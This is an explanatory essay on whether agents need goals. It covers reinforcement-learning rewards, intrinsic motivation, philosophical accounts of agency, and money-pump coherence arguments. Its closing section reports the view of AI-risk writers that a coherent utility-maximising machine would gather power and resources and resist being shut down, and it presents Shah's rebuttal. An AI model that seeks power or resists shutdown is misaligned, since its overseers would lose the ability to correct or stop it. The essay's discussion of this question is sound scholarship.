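# Agency without a fixed goal, and open-ended agents driven by intrinsic motivation

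## Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings from within, such as an animal foraging, a robot steering around furniture, or a program playing chess. Textbooks usually add that an agent pursues a goal, and engineers usually give artificial agents one in the form of a score to maximise. Some animal behaviour is hard to describe this way. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of newborns who wave their limbs for no clear purpose and rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built artificial agents that explore without an assigned task, using rewards for things such as surprise and novelty. Whether such a system has no goal or an unusual one depends largely on what "goal" means, and people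 who write about agents use the word in at least four ways.

### The standard learner

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. Murphy (2025) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent picks an action based on its current state, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise.

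The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if the agent's history matters, the designer has to include it in the state. Some states are terminal, such as a robot's battery being flat or an animal being dead, and the process ends when the agent reaches one.

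A standard learner maximises the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. Starting from state s and following policy π, that sum is worth on average

V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99 and there is a single reward of 1. The reward counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more.

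Changing the discount factor γ can also reverse a choice, even when the world and the rewards stay the same. Suppose one path leads to a reward of 1 two steps away, and another to a reward of 2 ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.81 and the far one 0.70, so the best policy takes the near one. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.98 and 1.81, so the best policy takes the far one. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans as if it had about 20 steps left.

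Every MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so an agent that has fully solved its task can take the same action every time it is in the same state without doing any worse. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) connects this textbook result with researchers' tendency to treat learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning.

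Entropy measures how far a policy is from that condition. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict and has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The same formula applies to actions. An agent that turns left at a fork half the time has 1 bit of action entropy there, and an agent with a deterministic policy has zero action entropy in every state. Some designers build agents to maximise entropy itself, added up over whole sequences of future actions and states (path entropy).

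### Four senses of "goal"

In the simplest sense, a goal is an end state that an agent can reach and be finished with, such as a summit, checkmate or a clean kitchen. Murphy describes a version of the MDP that formalizes this idea, with a reward of 1 when the current state is the goal state and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning researchers more often use "goal" to mean a function to maximise, for which "objective" is a less ambiguous word. Murphy's trick turns any end state into such a function, but many functions don't correspond to an end state. For example, Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss a simulated four-legged "ant" whose reward is proportional to its speed to the right, so there is no position at which its task is complete.

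A goal can also be a target that the agent picks for itself. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a target paired with a reward function that scores the agent against the current target. They reserve "task" for a reward that an expert assigns from outside. In a closed maze, for example, every position can serve as a target. One part of the agent selects a position, another part tries to reach it, and then the first part selects a new one. These self-set goals change while the agent runs, although the procedure that generates them may stay the same.

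Lastly, people ascribe goals to things because it helps them predict what will happen. A spectator who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict a good deal about the game, whatever the program's code looks like. But such descriptions are easy to produce. In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, one reader remarked that a suitable function plus perfect optimisation could describe trousers, screwdrivers and rocks, though for most things this would be very unhelpful. Anyone who uses "goal" in this sense therefore needs a standard for when the description is useful.

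### A thirsty animal

An example from Moreno-Bote and colleagues shows how an animal's goal can differ from what it maximises. Suppose that, throughout its life, an animal maximises the variety of places it visits and things it does there. It loses water as it moves around, and it becomes thirsty before it is dehydrated enough to die. Death is a terminal state that would end this variety, so the animal chooses one of two nearby wells, walks straight to it and drinks. Once its thirst is gone, it wanders off again.

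Moreno-Bote and colleagues arrange this in three layers. The objective, at the top, is a single quantity that never changes. Drives, such as thirst, are temporary needs that serve the objective and compete with one another. Goals, at the bottom, are what they define as plans with an end state, in this case a particular well. The animal's behaviour on the walk to the well is highly goal-directed and nearly deterministic. They treat water as only a means to the objective, which continues unchanged after the goal and the drive have ended.

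They put one objective at the top because an animal with only a collection of goals or reward functions would need something to decide which was active, and something else to decide what made that decision. They borrow the name "homungoalus" problem for this regress, after the homunculus, the little man inside the head who would need a smaller man inside his own. A single ordinary reward for food and water would also stop the regress, but they object that behaviour under it would shrink to a small repertoire.

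Other theories can explain the story of the well differently. On the usual reinforcement learning account, food and water are primary, and roaming is a way of finding more of them later. In the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, the drives themselves are primary, and an animal that is fed, watered and safe should have little reason to go anywhere. The evidence against Hull is fairly strong. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross electrified grids to reach one. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. These findings are weaker evidence against reward maximisation itself. Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made exploration rewarding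 in itself because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and such an animal would also roam after drinking.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the reward at the top of their hierarchy intrinsic, and they distinguish it mathematically from extrinsic reward. An extrinsic reward, such as sugar in the mouth or points in a game, is a function r(s, a) of only the state and the action. Design or nature fixes its value. An intrinsic reward, r(s, a, π), also depends on the agent's policy π.

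In the simplest case, the reward is −log π(a|s), which is larger for actions that the agent seldom takes. Suppose an agent, like the biased coin, turns left nine times in ten. A left turn then gives a reward of 0.15 bits and a right turn 3.32. The average is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the coin. If the agent starts turning right more often, the reward for right turns falls. When it turns left and right equally often, each turn gives 1 bit, which is the highest possible average. Fixed rewards for "left" and "right" could not reproduce this, because the reward for the same action in the same state depends on how often the agent takes it.

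Aubret and colleagues draw the boundary slightly differently. They define an extrinsic reward as one produced by a static function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience of its environment. Rewards for surprise and learning progress therefore count as intrinsic, because they change as the agent learns. Together, the two definitions give a usable rule: a reward is intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, knowledge or learning, and extrinsic if it depends only on states and actions.

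The rule is not strict, because designers have some freedom over what counts as the state. A bonus for visiting places the agent has rarely been is intrinsic because it depends on the agent's experience. But if a designer adds a tally of past visits to the state, the same bonus becomes an ordinary function of state and action, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Singh and colleagues, who allow reward functions to depend on an agent's entire history, conclude that no hard and fast computational features separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. As a stand-in for evolution, they searched for the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. In two sets of simulations, the best reward functions could produce both intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. They see the difference as one of degree, depending on how directly the rewarding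 behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

Intrinsic motivation has a different meaning in psychology, where the term began. Singh and colleagues trace it to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan quote the usual definition, from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci: doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". They illustrate it with children doing mathematics homework. A child who fears punishment has an extrinsic motive that comes from outside. A child who hopes for a good job has a motive that comes from within, but it is still extrinsic because the job is a separate outcome. Only the child who enjoys the mathematics has an intrinsic motive. So "intrinsic" does not mean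 "internal", and Singh and colleagues add that every reward signal in an animal is internal anyway.

The psychological and technical senses of "intrinsic" often pick out the same cases, but not always. Someone who sucks a sweet for pleasure is acting for inherent satisfaction, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues give sugar in the mouth as an example of extrinsic reward. Conversely, engineers often combine a game score with a novelty bonus in a weighted sum, so that the agent will come across points it would otherwise miss. The bonus is intrinsic in the technical sense, though the engineers included it to raise the score.

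Oudeyer and Kaplan thought "for its own sake" could be circular, and preferred a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Under this criterion, a motive is intrinsic if it rests mainly on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information is about. Seeking surprises of any kind is therefore intrinsic, while seeking water to keep the body in balance is not. Berlyne's criterion is much closer to the technical sense than to Ryan and Deci's.

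### How the question arose

Reinforcement learning has been concerned with goal-directed agents from early on. Abel and colleagues think the field is a good candidate for a general science of agents because it considers a whole agent with a goal in an uncertain world. They also observe that it has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP, but none of the agent. In practice, researchers start with an environment and a reward, and treat the agent as whatever solves the problem, so they rarely need to ask whether an agent could do without a goal. The nearest thing to a stated principle is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Even this hypothesis is about how to express goals and doesn't address whether an agent must have one.

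The question became pressing for people in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. From 2018, Shah argued in a series of essays that writing on AI risk assumed any superintelligent system would maximise some function over the long term. According to Shah, writers rarely stated this assumption but drew conclusions that depended on it, which made it hard to notice and harder to dispute. He claimed that programmers can write algorithms that select actions without searching through the options and rating their consequences, and that such an agent could act intelligently with no goal in mind. He still expected that advanced systems would probably be goal-directed by default, since goal-directed systems are economically efficient, but he denied that they had to be.

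People now give four answers to the question. The first is that an agent needs a fixed goal, meaning an outcome or reward function that is set in advance and stays the same while the agent acts and learns. On this view, a machine that maximises surprise has a fixed goal, though an odd one. The second is that an agent needs goals but may choose and discard them for itself. The third, Shah's, is that an agent needs no goal at all. The fourth is that having a goal depends partly on whether an observer predicts the system better by ascribing one to it. The animal at the well could support any of the first three answers, because it maximises one quantity all its life, chooses its own wells, and most of the time isn't going anywhere in particular.

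## What accounts of agency say about goals

Most philosophical accounts of agency start from human action. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of raising my arm once we subtract the fact that my arm goes up. The usual answer is an aim of some kind. Biologists later needed an account that also covered bacteria, which presumably have no aims in mind, and several replaced the aim with something more basic, such as staying alive. Critics of both approaches point to things people and animals do with no apparent aim.

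### Acting for a reason

The standard conception of action comes from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, its two core claims are that intentional action is more fundamental than action in general and that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. A reason here combines an aim with a belief about how to achieve it. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. On this view, an agent is any being that can act in this way.

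The conception also covers things people do by accident. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting him is still your action, because you did it by turning on the light, which you meant to do. A sneeze involves no intentional act, so it isn't an action.

Davidson argued that reasons explain actions by causing them. Larry might go to Gus only for a haircut, even though he also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's account, the desire for a haircut and the belief that Gus will provide one explain the trip because they caused Larry to go. Some philosophers reject this causal theory but still generally explain an action by identifying the agent's goal or intention.

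"Goal" here means an aim that the agent has in mind. Larry's goal is also an end state, since he is finished once his hair is short, and he chose it himself. It isn't fixed, because he will want something else tomorrow. The standard conception therefore supports the view that agents need goals but can adopt and drop them. It also defines agency as a capacity, so Larry is still an agent when he is asleep. Showing that an agent could have no aims at all would take much more than finding one aimless action.

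### Frankfurt's spider

Davidson himself described a problem for the causal theory. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that he loses his hold. His desire and belief cause the movement, and the movement brings about what he wants, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. In 1978, Harry Frankfurt tried to solve this by looking at what happens during a movement instead of what comes before it. In an action, the agent guides the movement as it unfolds, but the climber doesn't guide the loosening of his grip.

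Guidance doesn't require a sophisticated mind. A spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the movements have an aim for the spider, which is to get from one place to another. Lecture slides titled *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote Frankfurt's claim that the contrast between acting and merely being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Davidson could not have accepted this as agency in his own sense, because he thought only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

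The spider is a middle case, because its walk has a purpose but, on Frankfurt's account, needs no intention. If he is right, agency doesn't require an aim the agent has in mind or a reason it could weigh. The spider's walk still has an end state, the other side of the table. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler agents like this one.

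### Staying alive as a norm

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from the simplest agents. It criticizes existing definitions for relying on terms such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them, and proposes three conditions for agency that are each necessary and together sufficient.

Their first condition is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress by producing and repairing its own membrane.

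An agent must also be the active source of what it does, which they call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Statistical influence doesn't settle it either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it differ physically for only a split second. They settled on the ability to modulate an interaction. The state of the agent, S, and the state of the environment, E, continually affect each other:

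dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E)

F and G depend on background conditions, such as solid ground underfoot. For a limited time, the agent can change some of these conditions, p, by an amount Δp = h(S) that depends on its own state, S. The diver does this by jumping. Gravity controls nearly everything after the jump, but the diver has changed the conditions under which gravity acts.

The remaining condition is normativity: the interaction must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of physics, so they have no norms. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't answer to any norm of theirs. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

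| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by chemical gradients, depending on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

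A bacterium's norm is to stay alive. Its chemistry would run down if it stopped exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, so what it has to do doesn't depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. The bacterium doesn't need to represent this goal. More complex agents can also have psychological or cultural norms.

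Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents, though they acknowledge that "goal" usually refers to a specific state to reach and "norm" to a condition to respect. A bacterium can meet the norm of staying alive by keeping within certain limits, so the norm isn't obviously a function to maximise. Staying alive is also never finished, so it isn't a state to reach. But the norm is in place before the bacterium does anything and stays the same while it lives. The bacterium therefore has a fixed goal if the norm counts as one, but if only states to reach count as goals, Barandiaran and colleagues have defined agency without goals.

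Their definition also excludes most machines. A chess program doesn't have to win to keep existing, and people set the standard by which it wins or loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on this view, artificial systems lack even minimal agency.

Many biologists and psychologists still define agency by goals, though they mean different things by them. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* describes them as feedback control systems that pursue goals and monitor their own behaviour, and identifies early vertebrates as the first goal-directed agents among human ancestors. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports a view that agency is simply the ability to set immediate goals and act to attain them. On this view,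 an organism doesn't need to be given a lifelong goal to be an agent.

### Goals as necessary but not enough

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think goal-directedness is too common to define agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into stable or recurring behaviour, and an observer could pick out a preferred state for each. They include Barandiaran and colleagues among those who equate agency with such self-stabilisation. That seems a little unfair, since a thermostat fails Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition. Still, López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposal usefully separates four properties that other writers tend to treat as one.

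López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures that hold it together while matter and energy flow through it. It is goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It becomes an agent when it also changes how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. An animal that drinks before it is dangerously dehydrated would be a simple example. A system is open-ended if it can rebuild what it senses, what it can do, and the norms that define its future viability. This definition is stricter than the usual one. An agent that explores forever without changing its norms has no final task, but it would not count as open-ended under this definition.

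They describe a main biological route on which agents are a subset of goal-directed systems, but they allow for exceptions. They also say that the four properties form a partial order, which need not match the sequence in which the properties evolved. The goal is viability, as it was for the bacterium, but an open-ended system can revise the norms that define its viability, so its goal isn't fixed. On this account, a system needs a goal to become an agent and may later replace that goal, but throughout, some states are better for the system's continuation than others. They present the scheme as a research programme with provisional tests, so it's still unclear how well these thresholds classify real organisms.

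### Idle movements, habits and outbursts

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy used the term "sub-intentional acts" for things like idly moving your tongue around your mouth or your fingers on a table. You may do this without being aware of it, and the movement isn't part of anything you meant to do, or even a by-product of it. But it doesn't seem to be something that merely happens to you either, since you can usually stop as soon as you notice. David Chan argued similarly that mannerisms and some habits are actions, even though people don't perform them in the course of acting for a reason. Helen Steward took sub-intentional acts as evidence that philosophers had over-mentalised agency by requiring beliefs, desires or intentions behind everything an agent does.

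These cases count against the view that agency requires an aim the agent has in mind. They also count against requiring an end state, because no position of the tongue would complete the movement. Defenders of the standard conception can reply that such movements aren't actions. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, places automatic movements below the level of action, which begins when the agent uses her power to form intentions. This position is consistent, but it makes the disagreement partly about what counts as an "action".

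The norm-based reply is more informative. Fidgeting may relieve stiffness or boredom, in which case it serves a norm of the body even though the person has no aim in mind. If it serves no norm, Barandiaran and colleagues would have to class it with the tremor, which seems wrong because a person can stop fidgeting at will.

Habits and skills are harder to use as evidence for agency without a goal, because they usually have one. In *Mindlessness*, Di Nucci (2013) reports experiments by Sian Beilock and colleagues in which expert golfers performed better under time pressure than without it, while novices performed worse. In a related experiment, the experts did worse when they concentrated on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder. Di Nucci concludes that much of what people do without thinking is fully intentional and rational, although this is hard to account for with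 theories that explain actions by mental causes. The experiments are good evidence that skilled action doesn't need conscious attention to each movement, but they don't suggest that it can happen without a goal, since the golfers were all trying to play a good shot.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard theory usually reply that automatic motor routines serve a larger intention. A driver, for example, doesn't plan each movement of the wheel but intends to get home. Even jazz improvisers, who may not know what they will play next, have usually intended to play.

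In *Illusions of Intentionality*, Carruthers (2025) argues that people automatically use beliefs and desires to explain habitual, hurried, skilled and emotional actions, including their own, and that in many cases the explanation is an illusion. If he is right, the goal in those cases exists only in the description, and the fact that someone can always supply a purpose afterwards is weak evidence that there was one.

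Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) described a different kind of case, which she called arational actions. People jump for joy, or tear up a photograph of someone they hate, without believing that this will achieve anything. Hursthouse agreed that these actions are intentional but denied that people do them for a reason, in the sense of a desire combined with a belief about means. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, gives the similar example of someone who smashes a plate in anger. The smashing expresses the anger, but the person doesn't smash the plate in order to express it.

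Bloom, in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, replies on Davidson's behalf that every such case either fits Davidson's conditions or isn't intentional. I may want to break the plate and believe that throwing it will break it, which gives me the kind of desire and belief that Davidson requires. This seems right about the plate, where the aim is part of the act and the end state is a broken plate. Hursthouse's cases show that an action needs no purpose *beyond* the act. Jumping for joy is harder for Bloom to explain, because the jump doesn't have to turn out any particular way and its only aim, if it has one, is to jump.

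### Acting for no reason

Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe reject the standard conception's account of where agency comes from. They argue that agents have a basic power to initiate actions, which they can use spontaneously, for no reason and without a prior intention. Reasons may influence how an agent uses the power, sometimes decisively, but the power doesn't consist in responding to them. Some of these philosophers describe the power as a special kind of causation by the agent, while others appeal to acts of will that have no cause.

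Critics say that neither version explains what the agent's control consists in. Uncaused acts of will are also hard to reconcile with neuroscience if, as most philosophers now assume, they are events in the brain. These objections apply to the theory of the power, but people do still seem to act for no reason. Anscombe herself accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer to why someone did something intentionally.

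A spontaneous action has no prior aim and no purpose beyond itself, but the person may still aim to perform it. Kieran Setiya, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that someone who does something intentionally wants to do it, and that this desire keeps guiding the behaviour. On this view, if I raise my arm for no reason, I am still trying to raise it, and I will push harder if something blocks it. That aim is a goal only in a thin sense, because it lasts no longer than the action and doesn't explain why I chose that action over another.

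Some readings of classical Chinese philosophy deny that action always involves a goal. The Daoist ideal of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", is a way of acting that is neither involuntary nor goal-oriented. One illustration is Butcher Ding, who stops thinking about his work and carves in effortless harmony with it. His effortlessness doesn't quite show that he acts without a goal, because he still has to cut the meat into pieces.

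### Agency as inventiveness

Most of these arguments are about single actions of a person who has many goals at other times. In *Agency, Inventiveness, and Animal Play*, Tahar (2023) proposes a definition of animal agency that leaves out goals. She mainly argues against biologists and philosophers, such as Denis Walsh, who see organisms as active participants in evolution because they choose the behaviour that best suits their purposes.

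She objects that such accounts leave the organism very little to do, since it selects from a fixed repertoire of behaviours and natural selection has already set its goals, such as eating, reproducing and protecting its young. She also objects that these accounts are meant to do without intentions but keep the structure of intentional action, so a bird or a bacterium still looks like a rational agent choosing the best means to an end. She adds that researchers observe only what organisms do, not goal-directedness. They attribute purposes to the organisms and then look for an explanation of those purposes.

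For Tahar, an organism is an agent if it produces behaviour that meets two requirements. First, the organism itself must trigger the behaviour, so a deer's running meets this requirement but its falling into a trap doesn't. Second, the behaviour must be original, meaning that it lies outside the known repertoire and that neither genes nor their interaction with the environment can explain its form. If the behaviour also affects ecological conditions and selective pressures, the organism is an evolutionary agent.

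One of her examples is the Mauritius kestrel, which nested in holes in trees. After people introduced macaques to the island, many nests failed, until only two pairs were left. One pair then nested on a cliff, where the young were safe. Many other kestrels have since done the same, and the population has partly recovered. In 1987, observers in Puget Sound saw a killer whale carrying a dead salmon on its head. The behaviour spread to several neighbouring groups and later disappeared.

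The kestrel is weak evidence for agency without goals, because a goal-based account would also predict that kestrels try to nest safely. Tahar replies that the new nest may have helped the birds survive even though they didn't choose it for that purpose. This is possible, but it doesn't settle why they chose it. The salmon is a better example because it had no obvious use.

Her best evidence is play, which has no obvious short-term benefit. Animals at play borrow movements from hunting or fighting, change their form or order, and mostly do this when they feel safe. A cat chasing its tail treats the tail as prey. When it catches and bites the tail, it presumably feels that it has bitten itself, but it starts the game again. If catching the tail were an end state in the ordinary sense, the cat would stop there. Hyenas that play at fighting signal to each other that the fight isn't real.

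Play therefore counts against the view that the point of an activity is to reach an end state. Tahar's second objection counts against goals that observers ascribe, including those that Daniel Dennett and others justify by their success in prediction. Her argument leaves room for other kinds of goal. The cat does try to catch its tail, so the game includes a small, repeated aim. The norm of staying alive still applies, because animals tend to play when they are safe. Tahar thinks it likely that play makes animals more adaptable, though she stops short of saying that it evolved for this. Her argument also does not rule out a single objective, such as maximising the variety of one's actions. We would expect an animal with that objective to invent and play a great deal.

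Her definition has drawbacks that she partly accepts. It can be applied confidently mainly to some vertebrates, so Frankfurt's spider, walking as spiders normally do, would show no agency. Researchers can recognise an invention only if they have watched a group long enough to know its usual behaviour. They would also have to rule out genetic and environmental explanations, which is difficult in the wild. In another paper, Tahar is more inclusive and describes autonomous organisation, goal-directed choice and inventiveness as three distinct forms of agency, which depend to different degrees on individuality, playful flexibility and memory.

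### Definitions with no goal in them

Engineers have long used definitions that don't mention goals. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In philosophy, John Hyman defines an action as the causing of a change by a substance, and a human action as one that results from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. His definitions don't involve intention, will or choice. Bianchi criticises the definition of human action in *On Action and Integration*.

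Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, give a definition that researchers can calculate from a record of behaviour. At each step, the record contains the agent's state S, its action A and the resulting state S′. H(A|S) is the entropy of the action that remains once the state is known. The mutual information MI(A; S′|S) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the next state beyond what the current state already reveals. A system exhibits agency if it meets three conditions:

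- Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state doesn't fully determine the action.
- Effect: MI(A; S′|S) > 0, so the action makes a difference to what happens next.
- Predictive asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′|S, A) − H(S, A|S′) is not zero, so predicting the outcome from the state and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty from working backwards.

Hafez and colleagues compared a double pendulum, a passive but chaotic physical system, with agents trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In 600 simulations of the pendulum, ΔH never differed from zero by more than 0.0007. The agents' average ΔH was −0.56, calculated without using the robot's reward. When the researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings in 168 trials, monitoring based on these information measures detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44 per cent. The measures evidently track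 something other than success at the task. The experiment measured agency without referring to a goal, but it did not test an agent that lacked one, because the robot had learned by maximising a reward.

When a system is running steadily, meeting the choice condition automatically satisfies the third condition, asymmetry. The terms in ΔH simplify to H(S′) − H(S, A), the entropy of outcomes minus the joint entropy of states and actions. In steady running, the states after an action are as varied as the states before it, so H(S′) = H(S) and ΔH is exactly −H(A|S).

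The choice condition also excludes some of the clearest examples of goal pursuit. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has H(A|S) = 0, so it isn't an agent, however well it plays. The same is true of a standard learner that has settled on a deterministic optimal policy. The definition excludes both unless S leaves out some of the information that determines their actions.

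Hafez and colleagues' definition leaves out all four senses of "goal", since it mentions no end state, no function to maximise, no self-chosen target and no observer who ascribes a purpose. It also leaves out norms, as the Parkinson's tremor shows. If the person's recorded state doesn't fully determine each jerk of the hand, and the jerks affect what happens next, the tremor meets the conditions for choice and effect. In steady conditions, it also meets the third. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the tremor because no norm of the person's own governs it. Hafez and colleagues have no such condition, and to add one they would need a standard by which the hand's movements could go right or wrong.

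## Whether rational behaviour requires a goal

A definition of agency can leave out goals, but a very capable agent might still need a goal. Many writers on AI risk have argued that it would, because an agent that makes inconsistent choices will keep losing things it wants, so an agent clever enough to avoid such losses must act as if it were maximising some single quantity. The argument relies on the money pump, an old device from decision theory.

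### A money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the example of a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship with a salary of $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth losing $500. But you prefer C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to you than the difference in rank.

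You hold contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. You pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You now have the contract you started with and are $60 poorer. If your preferences stay the same, the dean can start again, and ten rounds would cost you $600.

An obvious defence is to look ahead. If you know that the dean will offer only these three swaps, you can see that you would accept the last one and end up back at A. So you would stop after the first swap and keep C, which you prefer to A.

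Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to let you keep A and end the discussion. If you refuse, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if you refuse that, a free swap of A for C. You know you would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is in effect a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A less $20. You prefer A to B by more than $20, so you pay. You have paid $20 to keep a contract you already had, even though you knew the whole scheme in advance.

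### From consistent choices to utility

Cyclic preferences break one of the four axioms in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem is about choices between gambles, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ p·u. No such numbers exist for the three contracts, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. Gustafsson defends three of the axioms with money pumps and has something close to a money pump for the fourth, continuity.

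Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied this reasoning to machines in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, but she then trades away two oranges for less than that. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated because she would have been strictly better off making no trades.

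Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent doesn't waste what it wants in this way, we can describe it as having consistent utilities, even if it has no numbers in mind. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives, and spends a fixed budget as well as possible, will act as if each life had a consistent price in dollars. He adds that a much more intelligent machine would look coherent to people, because they would probably be unable to spot any remaining inconsistencies. He also says that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value.

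Other writers, reasoning from coherence, also expect a machine that maximises expected utility to look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah accepts the mathematics but denies that it leads to goal-directed behaviour. He points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, provided the function can depend on the whole history of what has happened. For any agent with a deterministic policy, we can write down

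U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which may be maximising a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The professor who trades in a circle may likewise have wanted exactly that series of swaps. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but Grace notes that nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip.

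A simpler way to show this is to set r(s, a) = 0 for every state and action. Every policy then has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that picks actions at random. Knowing that an agent's behaviour is optimal for *some* reward therefore gives us no information about what it will do.

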